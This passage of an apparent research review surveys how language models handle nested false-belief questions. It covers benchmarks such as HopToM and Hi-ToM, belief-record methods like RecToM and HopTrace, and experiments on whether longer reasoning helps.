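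Small differences between neighbouring orders mean little. The 200 questions at each order share only ten patterns of events, so one unusually easy or hard pattern can move a score by as much as ten points. The drop from first to fourth order is much too large for one such pattern to explain.

The long wording of nested questions could itself make them difficult. The controls help to test this because they nest as many minds as the full-order questions. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, did clearly better on the controls at second, third and fourth order, so wording can't be the only cause of their errors. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller difference in the same direction at fourth order. The other three frontier models did badly on both kinds of question at fourth order, which leaves open whether the events or the wording caused their errors.

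One model did far better when it could choose from a list of answers. You et al. repeated the 900 questions about the narratives with seven options each. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.2% to 44.0%, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. Options let a model rule out wrong answers, but these came from places and states mentioned in the story and could include the answer for a shorter chain. Elimination alone therefore seems unlikely to take a model above 90%, and Claude Opus 5.5 can apparently work out far more than its open answers suggest. Chain-of-thought prompts and other methods also raised scores on the open questions, so the table shows how these models perform when they answer directly, not the best they can do.

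### Answering for a shorter chain

When Gemma and Qwen3 got a fourth-order question wrong, they often gave the right answer to a shallower one. In the cake story, this would mean answering "the fridge", where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. Such answers made up 75% of Gemma's fourth-order errors and 50% of Qwen3's. At second order, the most common error was to give the innermost person's own belief, as GPT-4 often seems to have done on Hi-ToM.

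These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a fourth-order question contains three shorter chains whose answers may cover many of the places a story mentions. A model guessing at random would often pick one of them. Comparing questions is more informative. Different events can leave an object in the same place, so even a question with full effective order sometimes has the same answer as a simpler one. From second order upwards, Gemma got 64% of such questions right and Qwen3 got 56%. When no simple shortcut led to the right answer, both got only about 10%.

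You et al. then tested which parts of a story the models were using. While a model answered, they blocked its access to one paragraph and measured how much less probable its original answer became. When that answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the whole question typically made the answer more than 100,000 times less probable. Hiding a paragraph that settles only a shorter chain had a far smaller effect.

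The pattern reversed for errors that matched a shorter chain. Hiding the paragraph that determines the shorter chain's answer had the largest effect in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's, while hiding the paragraph needed for the correct answer made almost no difference. In the cake example, a model that wrongly answers "the fridge" is relying on the paragraph in which Ben moves the cake, and the scene with all three people around the shelf has almost no effect on its answer.

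The first half of this result is partly expected. The paragraph in which Ben moves the cake is the one that mentions the fridge, so hiding it would make "the fridge" a less likely answer however the model had reached it. The second half is better evidence because it shows that the model wasn't weighing the right event against the wrong one. The test therefore supports the conclusion that these errors come from retrieving the wrong evidence, but it doesn't show that the model first worked out what Amy thinks Ben thinks and then stopped.

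In another experiment, You and colleagues copied parts of the model's internal state from one third-order question to another that differed in one name. Information about the changed person mostly travelled from that person's name to the point where the model answers without passing through the other names. This suggests that the models don't build up a nested belief one mind at a time, as the solution to the cake story does, though they may still represent some of the intermediate beliefs.

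Research on simpler sentences is consistent with this explanation. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of a model's internal state holds the colour, while another selects whether to answer with Anna's belief or reality. A preliminary result suggests that second-order beliefs, about what one person thinks another believes, are held in the same place but selected separately. If so, a model could have the right information but select the wrong perspective, and answer as if fewer beliefs were nested.

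However, that result needs a better test. In the second-order items, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The answer matches Ben's own belief, which the text states, so a model could ignore Anna and still be right.

### People struggle too

You and colleagues also gave three of the HopToM stories to 20 people, who typed their answers and could not reread a story once the questions began. They got 33.3% of the full-order questions right. Accuracy was 58.3% at first order, 31.7% at second, 58.3% at third, 6.7% at fourth and 11.7% at fifth. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls.

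The comparison with the models is unfair because the models had the whole text available when they answered. People who got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right had probably forgotten some of the story. With only three stories, the uneven scores across orders may also come from the particular questions.

Memory can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, though. In *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) left the story on the screen while people answered. They suspected earlier studies had overestimated people's ability, because readers could often reach the right answer by following only part of the chain. In one true-or-false question meant to require nine levels, 14 of the 16 shorter chains give the same answer as the full one. Street and colleagues modelled their test on this family of tasks.

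Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which the characters' views differ more. In one, a child's drawing moves around a house and garden, and the question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. People got 80% of the fifth-level questions right on the older stories but only 17% on the new ones, where guessing among the seven options would give 14%.

People did better in other experiments. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports that students stayed above chance up to seven levels. They averaged 85% when they chose between two continuations of a story and 81% when they judged a single continuation true or false. But some pairs of continuations differed only in whether one character knew what another knew, so a reader who remembered that one fact could choose correctly. The true-or-false version prevented such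 comparisons, but a reader who followed only part of the chain might still have answered correctly. GPT-3, a much older model, did about as well as the students up to four levels and then fell behind.

So people, like models, do poorly on deeply nested beliefs, and a model that fails a fourth-order question hasn't necessarily failed at something most adults can do. The causes may still differ. Nobody has shown that people's mistakes come from retrieving evidence for a shorter chain, and the models that You and colleagues tested did not have to remember the story. People's accuracy at the fifth level rose to 45% when Wilson and colleagues offered a large bonus, encouraged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and led them up from the first-level question one mind at a time.

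## Tracking beliefs in explicit records

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people did better on deeply nested questions partly because they had pen and paper. A language model can get similar help from a belief record, which lists who observed each event and who knows about that observation. Since 2023, researchers have built several methods that use such records, usually with an ordinary program doing part of the work.

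### Why one filter is not enough

SimToM, which removes the events a character doesn't know about, has no good way to work out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. The correct answer is "shelf", but no single filter gives it. Filtering the story to what Carol saw gives "box", which is her actual belief, but Amy doesn't know that Carol watched. Filtering to what Amy saw also gives "box", and filtering to what Ben saw gives "fridge".

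You and colleagues found that SimToM averaged 49.6% across four frontier models on all 1,800 HopToM questions, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. SimToM did better on Hi-ToM, where most of the deeper questions depend on only one or two events. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Perspective* that GPT-5.4 scored 89.8% on Hi-ToM with SimToM and 77.8% with chain-of-thought.

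### A record for every chain of people

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate record for each chain of people. One record holds what Carol believes, another what Ben thinks Carol believes, and so on. The method goes through the story sentence by sentence and updates a chain's record only if everyone in the chain witnessed the event described. The record for Amy, Ben and Carol therefore stops changing when Carol leaves, and it still lists the cake as on the shelf.

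Language models work out what each sentence changes and which older facts it contradicts. A program decides who witnessed each event, updates the records of what each character believes, and picks the one relevant to the question. A language model then reads only the sentences used to build that record and answers a plain factual question, such as where a cake is. On ToMi, this method raised GPT-3's accuracy by 38 points to 92%.

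The number of records grows quickly. With five people and fourth-order questions, as in Hi-ToM, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible chains, though a program can skip those that no question asks about.

The rule for witnesses is also crude, because it counts everyone connected to the place where something happens. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) points out that this makes everyone in a room aware of a character's unspoken opinion. The rule also fails for Carol at the window, because counting her as a witness wrongly changes what Amy thinks Carol believes, while leaving her out misses that Carol knows about the box.

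TimeToM, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeToM*, developed, numbers the sentences of a story as points in time. The model lists what each person knows about along this timeline, and a solver finds the times that the people in the question share. In the cake story, the five times are the opening scene, Carol's exit, Ben's move, Ben's exit and Amy's move:

Amy = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, Ben = {1, 2, 3, 4}, Carol = {1, 2, 5}

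All three share only times 1 and 2, when the cake was on the shelf. The model gets this result as feedback on its first attempt, then answers again. On ToMi's second-order questions, GPT-4 scored 94.5% with TimeToM, compared with 65.5% for a direct prompt and 75.8% for SimToM.

But an intersection is the same whichever person comes first. Amy and Carol share times 1, 2 and 5, so the solver answers "box" both for what Carol thinks Amy thinks and for what Amy thinks Carol thinks, but only the first answer is right. The solver can't represent one person watching another without being noticed.

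### Weighing possible beliefs

*AutoToM* attaches probabilities to what people might believe or want. Its method, Bayesian inverse planning, assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs and goals, then reasons back from what they did. This is close to how the pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Act model reasons back from an utterance to what the speaker meant. If *V* stands for the mental states and *X* for what an observer can see, the calculation is

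P(*V* | *X*) ∝ P(*V*, *X*)

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model choose which mental states matter, propose a few possibilities for each, and estimate separate probabilities, such as how likely a person would be to act as she did if she held a certain belief. The method then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or an earlier event, penalizing each extra mental state.

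In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. At first the method uses only the state of the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, and it estimates a 0.5 probability that she thinks the roses are fresh. Her goal and action provide the missing evidence, because a florist making an anniversary bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged.

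With GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 80.9% over five tests, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The largest gain, from 44.0% to 75.5%, was on MMToM-QA, which asks about people's beliefs and goals as they look for things in a house. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM scored 72.5%, barely above SimToM's 71.0%. So AutoToM seems most useful for inferring what someone wants or believes from what they do, which the other record-based methods mostly don't attempt.

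### Building one perspective inside another

RecToM, which Lei and colleagues introduced in June 2026, solves the filtering problem by applying the filters in order. It builds Amy's perspective from the whole story, then Ben's from Amy's, and then Carol's from Ben's.

The model first turns each sentence into facts that become true and facts that stop being true. A program uses these to calculate the state of the world after each event:

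*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *R*ₜ) ∪ *A*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is the set of facts that hold after event *t*, *R*ₜ contains the facts to remove and *A*ₜ the facts to add. To build a person's perspective, the model judges which states and events that person could observe. The method then fills in what the person believes at each point:

*b*ₜ = *s*ₜ if the person observes the state, and *b*ₜ = *f*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ) if not

When a person does not observe the event *e*ₜ, the function *f* keeps their previous belief unless they learn of the event in another way, such as being told. The person's completed perspective then replaces the original story for the next person in the question.

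| Perspective | Opening scene | After Ben's move | After Amy's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole story | Shelf | Fridge | Box |
| Amy's | Shelf | Fridge | Box |
| Ben's, built from Amy's | Shelf | Fridge | Fridge |
| Carol's, built from Ben's | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf |

*Location of the cake in each perspective that RecToM would build for the question.*

After the last step, the model answers the question by reading the cake's location from Carol's final state. It also handles the effects of spoken claims, while the program carries out the ordinary additions and removals.

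The prompts contain human-written rules about who can observe what. Under the rules for Hi-ToM, characters observe what happens in a room while they are in it, everyone notices entries and exits, and only the speaker and listener hear a private remark. These rules don't cover someone watching through a window, so the cake story would need another rule.

Lei and colleagues also prove that the resulting beliefs satisfy KD45, a standard logic of belief in which no one believes both a statement and its negation. The proof doesn't guarantee that RecToM attributes the right beliefs to a character. In one story, a branch falls from a tree, and the text states that Leonardo doesn't notice. The model judged that he did, so RecToM built a consistent but mistaken perspective for him.

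On 400 Hi-ToM questions, RecToM scored 100% with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, 99.5% with Gemma 4 and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. The best competing method for each model scored between 84% and 92%. The program contributed very little, since accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points when the model did the updating itself under the same rule. Removing the explicit states, so that each perspective was only a list of observed events, lowered accuracy by 4 to 11 points.

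### Searching one record for every question

HopTrace, which You and colleagues published in October 2026 together with HopToM, has the model read the story once and write a list of records. A program then answers every question from that list. Each record has the form

*E*ₜ = *V*ₜ[πₜ; Δₜ](*m*ₜ)

where *m*ₜ is the new value, such as the cake's location, Δₜ lists the people whose own belief changes to that value, and πₜ shows who had access to the event and who knew about whose access. People in the same group all know that the others saw it. An arrow means that one group observed the next without being noticed. A further mark identifies someone whom others wrongly believe to have seen the event.

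| Record | Access (π) | Own belief changes (Δ) | Location (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {Amy, Ben, Carol} | Amy, Ben, Carol | Shelf |
| 2 | {Amy, Ben} | Amy, Ben | Fridge |
| 3 | {Carol} → {Amy} | Amy, Carol | Box |

*The cake story as HopTrace records.*

The solver searches the records separately for each layer of the question, starting with the latest record and stopping at the first one that supports the chain. For Amy alone, any record that changes her own belief counts, so the search stops at record 3. For a longer chain, the first person must be in the outermost group, and each later person must be in the same group as the one before or in the next group along an arrow. The search for Amy and Ben stops at record 2, and the search for Amy, Ben and Carol stops at record 1, so the answer is the shelf. Only the search for the full chain determines the answer, but the others show how the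 layers differ and give the effective order.

The arrow also separates the two questions that TimeToM's intersection confuses, because a chain can follow it only from Carol to Amy.

Stepping backwards from Amy's latest update to Ben's latest update before that, and then to Carol's, works for the cake story but not in general. Suppose Ben had moved the cake to the counter while Carol secretly watched, and then to the fridge. Stepping backwards from the fridge would lead to the counter, the last place Carol saw the cake before that. But Ben doesn't know she saw it there, so the answer should still be the shelf. When You and colleagues replaced the separate searches with stepping backwards, accuracy fell by 39.9 points. It fell by 23.5 points when they flattened the access groups into a plain list of observers.

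| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

*Accuracy by order on HopToM's 500 narrative questions with full effective order, in per cent, averaged over GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. From You and colleagues.*

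HopTrace has a large advantage from third order upwards but none at second order, and it does better at fifth order than at second. The fifth-order answers probably depend on early scenes in which everyone is together, which are easy to record. Second-order questions are more likely to depend on someone watching unnoticed or being deceived, which a model can easily record wrongly.

HopTrace also uses few tokens (the units of text that models process), because it reads each story once for all the questions about it. It used about 4,200 tokens per story to answer nine questions, while TimeToM used about 86,000 and RecToM about 165,000 to answer five.

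The comparison on HopToM favours HopTrace in one respect, because You et al. designed the stories and checked the answers with the same kind of record that HopTrace produces. On a sample of 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100% when they replaced the model's records with correct ones. This shows that the remaining errors came from the records. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, though, because a solver using the rules behind the answer key was always likely to get everything right.

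Weaker models write worse records. On all 1,800 questions, Gemma 4 31B improved from 33.2% with a direct prompt to 67.7% with HopTrace, while Qwen3-32B improved only from 25.3% to 38.7%. Qwen3's records often left out unnoticed observers and people who others wrongly believed had seen something.

### Why RecToM scored lower in the second study

You et al. also ran the methods on Hi-ToM, where RecToM averaged only 72.0% across their four models. Both studies used Gemini 3 Flash, which allows a closer comparison.

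| Method | Lei and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 92.3 | 70.6 |
| TimeToM | 87.8 | 45.6 |
| RecToM | 98.5 | 67.5 |
| HopTrace | – | 87.6 |

*Accuracy on Hi-ToM with Gemini 3 Flash, in per cent.*

Part of the difference may come from Hi-ToM's unreliable answer key. Each question in the public *Hi-ToM Dataset* has two versions, one for a direct prompt and one for chain-of-thought, and their answers conflict for 138 of the 600 questions across all orders. You and colleagues scored the methods against these answers as published. If they counted both versions, even a perfect method could score no more than (1,200 − 138) / 1,200 = 88.5%, and HopTrace's 87.6% would be close to this maximum.

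If Lei and colleagues used the same data, they must have included some of the conflicting questions, because they tested 80 fourth-order questions and only 65 have the same answer in both versions. RecToM got all 80 right with two of the models, so Lei and colleagues probably used just one version, with answers that agree with RecToM's rules.

The answer key explains at most 11.5 points of RecToM's 31-point drop. HopTrace scored 20 points higher than RecToM with the same answer key. Different reasoning settings may explain more of the drop. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini at its default, high reasoning effort, whereas You and colleagues did not request extended thinking in their main runs. This difference would also explain why chain-of-thought lost 22 points. But RecToM still scored 97.3% at Gemini's low setting, so its score didn't seem to depend much on reasoning effort.

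RecToM lost about nine points more than chain-of-thought did, and TimeToM lost about 20 more. Both methods rely on several linked prompts, and a small change in how one prompt describes observation could affect everything after it. You et al. adapted the prompts, but the appendix that is supposed to describe the changes gives only running times. The two studies don't provide enough information to separate the effects of the prompts from those of the settings.

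The same doubt applies to RecToM's 54.9% on HopToM. RecToM scored 74.5% on first-order questions, well below chain-of-thought, although these questions involve only one perspective and no nesting. The observation rules may not have suited HopToM's stories, which include secret watching and people who are present but not paying attention. RecToM would probably do better with rules written for these stories.

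Other methods have also done poorly when rival researchers tested them. Lei and colleagues found that SymbolicToM (69.8%) and AutoToM (73.8%) both scored below chain-of-thought (77.8%) on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4, mainly because they mishandled what characters told each other. AutoToM had scored almost as high in its own paper with the much older GPT-4o. Saxena and colleagues turned SymbolicToM into a two-stage prompt in which the model does the tracking. This was their best prompt for Llama-3.1-8B on Hi-ToM, but it added only about six points.

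### How much of the difficulty is keeping track

If a model can write correct records but can't answer the question from the story, part of its failure comes from losing track of events rather than misunderstanding them. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which You and colleagues had the models search their own records instead of having the program do it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from about 73% to 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from about 71% to 34%. Both models had recorded enough to answer most of the questions but could not search those records reliably.

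GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well without the program, because they could search the list of records themselves. When they reasoned from the prose instead, they scored under 60% on the same kind of question. For these models, the benefit comes from the records and the search rules. RecToM's results are similar, in that explicit states mattered much more than the program.

Claude may not need the records, though. With a direct prompt and a list of answers to choose from, it got 89.2% of the full-order questions right. HopTrace got 76.8% without answer options, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

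In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from each step. GPT-4o translated each story into a starting state and a list of actions. A program then checked whether each action was possible and calculated its effects, and GPT-4o used the result to answer.

| Test | Chain-of-thought | List of actions | Checked states | People |
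|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4 | 77.4 | 88.3 | 82.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 41.8 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 |

*GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent, from Yi and colleagues.*

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such tests mainly for unreliable reading and tracking, and much less for weak reasoning about beliefs. This conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs, because their program also records which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Someone who considers working that out part of theory of mind could say that the program did some of that reasoning. *Who Knows What* (2026) makes the related point that tracking states mainly establishes what happened and leaves open what each person knows about it.

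Some errors remained even with a correct record. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's failures and classified 27 as mistakes in reasoning about beliefs or alternatives. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there, but GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips.

These methods also require considerable human input. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules for how actions change the world, its scores fell to 74.9% on MMToM-QA and 78.9% on MuMA-ToM, slightly below its scores with only a list of actions. Written rules suit stories about objects and rooms because a few rules cover nearly everything that can happen in them. You and colleagues acknowledge that their records leave out uncertainty, degrees of trust and beliefs that people infer from indirect cues.

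Implied meaning often depends on those things. A record could state that Omar told Lena about his exam and that both of them know this, but no rule about observation would derive a refusal from it. RecToM also takes spoken claims literally, so a stated location replaces whatever the listener believed before. Such a rule would make the listener take an ironic "X is a fine friend" as praise. AutoToM is better suited to such remarks because it considers what a speaker wants. It raised GPT-4o's score from 63.6% to 81.4% on MuMA-ToM, where some questions ask whether a speaker means to help or hinder someone. According to *UserHarness* (2026), which tests another method of this kind, the remaining errors on MuMA-ToM come from combining what the listener now believes with the speaker's intention.

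Records are more promising when an implicature depends on what the speaker has seen. It is easy to record that Laura has opened two of the three letters, or that a director can't see the smallest star. The model would still have to recognise that the entry affects what the speaker means. The solver for the cake story doesn't have to do this, because the question names the people whose views matter.

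## Whether more reasoning helps

Belief records handle part of the task outside the model. A simpler option is to let the model reason for longer, either with a chain-of-thought prompt or by using a reasoning model, which is trained to write long reasoning before it answers. This works well in mathematics and programming, but results on belief tasks conflict. The main dispute is whether long reasoning causes errors or is just more common on hard questions.

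### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three multiple-choice tests. The questions go up to fourth order in Hi-ToM, second order in ToMATO and first order in ToMBench.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 60.7 / 54.7 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 79.7 / 80.3 |
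| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Gong and colleagues.*

The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every one on ToMATO, and lower in three of the five on Hi-ToM. The widest gap was on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6%.

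The ordinary models were probably doing some reasoning on Hi-ToM too, because their scores in the table apparently combine its direct and chain-of-thought versions. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.5% with a direct prompt and 72.3% with chain-of-thought, and Qwen3-32B scored 52.5% and 64.7%. Each model's score in the table is exactly halfway between its two scores in that experiment. So for Qwen3-32B, both kinds of reasoning beat a direct answer. The size of the chain-of-thought gain is uncertain, because the official answers to the two versions often conflict.

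### Longer responses and more errors

On Hi-ToM, most of DeepSeek-R1's errors came in very long responses, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong responses were most common on the higher-order questions. Gong and colleagues call this a collapse of slow thinking. But the extra thinking may not have caused the errors, because a hard question can make a model both think for longer and get the answer wrong.

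The correlation between response length and accuracy can be misleading, as results in mathematics show. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that a small model's accuracy on competition problems dropped sharply as its responses grew longer. But when *Mid-Think* (2026) made a model answer from only part of its reasoning, accuracy on mathematics and science questions rose steadily with the share kept. Longer responses can therefore be less accurate on average even when cutting them short would lower their accuracy further.

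Experiments that control the amount of reasoning are better evidence. Gong and colleagues varied o3's reasoning effort, which controls how much it thinks. Its Hi-ToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, but effort made almost no difference on ToMATO and ToMBench. They also stopped the Qwen3 models' reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made them answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B's Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning switched off. The best limit varied with the model and the test.

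### Stopping early and hiding the options

Since no single limit suited every case, Gong and colleagues designed a method called Slow-to-Fast, which counts how often a model writes "wait". Reasoning models tend to write this word before rechecking something or changing approach. When the model is about to write it for the third time, a program inserts a sentence to end the thinking and prompt a quick answer.

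| Model | Hi-ToM | With Slow-to-Fast | ToMATO | With Slow-to-Fast | ToMBench | With Slow-to-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1 | 55.7 | 64.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 | 39.7 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 | 45.1 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 62.6 |

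*Accuracy in per cent, from Gong and colleagues.*

The method helped most on Hi-ToM, but the gains ranged from 0.2 to 13 points. On Hi-ToM and ToMATO, the method only brought Qwen3-8B back to about its accuracy without reasoning.

Gong and colleagues' other method, Think-to-Match, hides the answer options until the model has finished thinking. They had noticed that reasoning models often tried to justify one of the options instead of working through the story. When they removed Hi-ToM's options and asked for an open answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Think-to-Match improved accuracy on Hi-ToM but not on the other two tests, whose questions are more open. For example, a model asked why one child smiled at another can think of a good reason that is not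 among the options.

### Unfinished answers

A limit on output length could be a simpler explanation for many of these results. Gong and colleagues set a maximum output of 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. English text usually has four or five characters per token, so the limit falls at roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is where DeepSeek-R1's errors peak. A response cut off before the model gave its answer would have counted as wrong, however good the reasoning was.

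*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a much higher limit of 24,000 tokens. Every finished answer to the original problems was right, but accuracy over all the problems was only 87.0%.

Cut-off answers would explain why making Qwen3-8B answer after 1,500 tokens helped so much, and why Slow-to-Fast helped most on the test with the longest responses. Removing the options might help for the same reason, because the model then has less to discuss. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, high effort would have used up more of it. The limit is less likely to explain the losses on ToMATO, where DeepSeek-R1's errors were less concentrated in long responses.

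The experiments show that stopping a model early and making it answer can raise its score under these settings, but not that further thinking turned right answers into wrong ones. To test that, researchers would have to find when a model first reaches the right answer and check whether it later changes to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses this design on other kinds of question.

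Too much reasoning may still do some harm. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes two explanations for the fall. Each extra step may add a chance of error, or the model may be unable to attend reliably to so much text. Neither explanation is specific to reasoning about minds. On algorithmic puzzles, *BeyondBench* (2025) found that going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5-nano's score from 52% to 96%, hardly affected GPT-5's, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 88%.

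### Switching reasoning on and off

The cleanest comparison is between the same model with and without reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn made this comparison in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), testing Claude both ways, along with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, on several tests from psychology.

Claude answered every Sally and Ann question correctly both with and without thinking, and did equally well on Strange Stories in both conditions. On longer stories with true-or-false statements, it scored 100% with thinking and 92% without. The largest difference was on 14 new stories that resemble well-known false-belief tests but change an important detail, where Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without.

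In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "Nike shoes", and then reads the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it said that Jake had packed the box and corrected its answer. Such corrections earned half a point, as did reasoning that came close to the right answer. The whole three-point difference comes from six stories in which Claude got half a point without thinking and a full point with it.

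De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of understanding minds. The half points fit this conclusion well, though 14 stories is a very small sample.

Thinking didn't help with four stories in which the person can see the object, for example because it is on a suitcase rather than inside it. Claude got none of them right with or without thinking, and no model got full credit on any of them. In its reasoning about one, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would be right for the usual version.

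### Altered false-belief stories

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) tested such changes more systematically in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven basic stories and up to ten alterations of each, which produced 1,088 questions. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model state after every sentence what the main character believed, similar to a simple belief record.

| Alteration | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
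|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 89.6 |
| The container is transparent | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| The object is on the container, not in it | 32.9 | 24.2 |
| The person can't read or understand the label | 35.4 | 27.1 |
| The person filled or labelled the container | 45.9 | 50.4 |
| The question is about someone else's belief | 71.5 | 77.1 |
| The object changes by itself, as when a mango ripens | 55.7 | 43.6 |
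| The story contains irrelevant details | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| The person relies on what usually happens | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Someone known to lie describes the contents | 36.1 | 61.1 |
| The person guesses from what others know she likes | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| All stories, including unaltered ones | 49.9 | 53.8 |

*Accuracy on false-belief questions, in per cent, averaged over six models. From Nickel and colleagues.*

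Chain-of-thought helped overall, but far more with the familiar, unaltered stories than with the altered ones. The average gap between the two grew from about 20 points with a direct prompt to about 41 with chain-of-thought. Accuracy fell for four of the alterations.

Nickel and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought can make a model give too little weight to a detail from early in the story. If a story mentions that Charlie can't read and later describes a label, a model that updates his belief sentence by sentence may do so as if he had read the label. In five of the six models, chain-of-thought helped substantially only when the steps were correct, so the written steps seem to have affected the answers.

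The results for individual alterations are imprecise because each model answered only about 8 to 14 false-belief questions per alteration. Llama 3 70B scored 50% on objects that change by themselves, for example, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' reasoning, so the study covers only prompted reasoning.

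### Who knows what in a conversation

FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses small talk among several people. One person leaves, the others share new information, and that person may come back. Some questions are about what a participant believes about that information, and others require a list of everyone who knows it or could answer a question about it. Under the strict score, a model must answer all the questions about a piece of information correctly.

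De Haan and colleagues reprint 2025 results on how reasoning effort affected two OpenAI models' performance on FANToM and on a reworded version of ToMi.

| Model and effort | FANToM, strict score | ToMi, false beliefs | ToMi, true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 28.3 | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, medium | 30.2 | 96.0 | 45.5 |
| o1, high | 37.9 | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini, low | 0.0 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium | 1.9 | 90.5 | 38.5 |
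| o3-mini, high | 1.9 | 99.5 | 28.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from de Haan and colleagues.*

More reasoning effort helped o1 on FANToM and on true beliefs, whereas Gong and colleagues found the opposite with o3 on Hi-ToM. It raised o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs by 37 points and lowered its accuracy on true beliefs by the same amount. The model apparently became more likely to answer as if people had missed something, whether or not they had. On a test with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like a large improvement.

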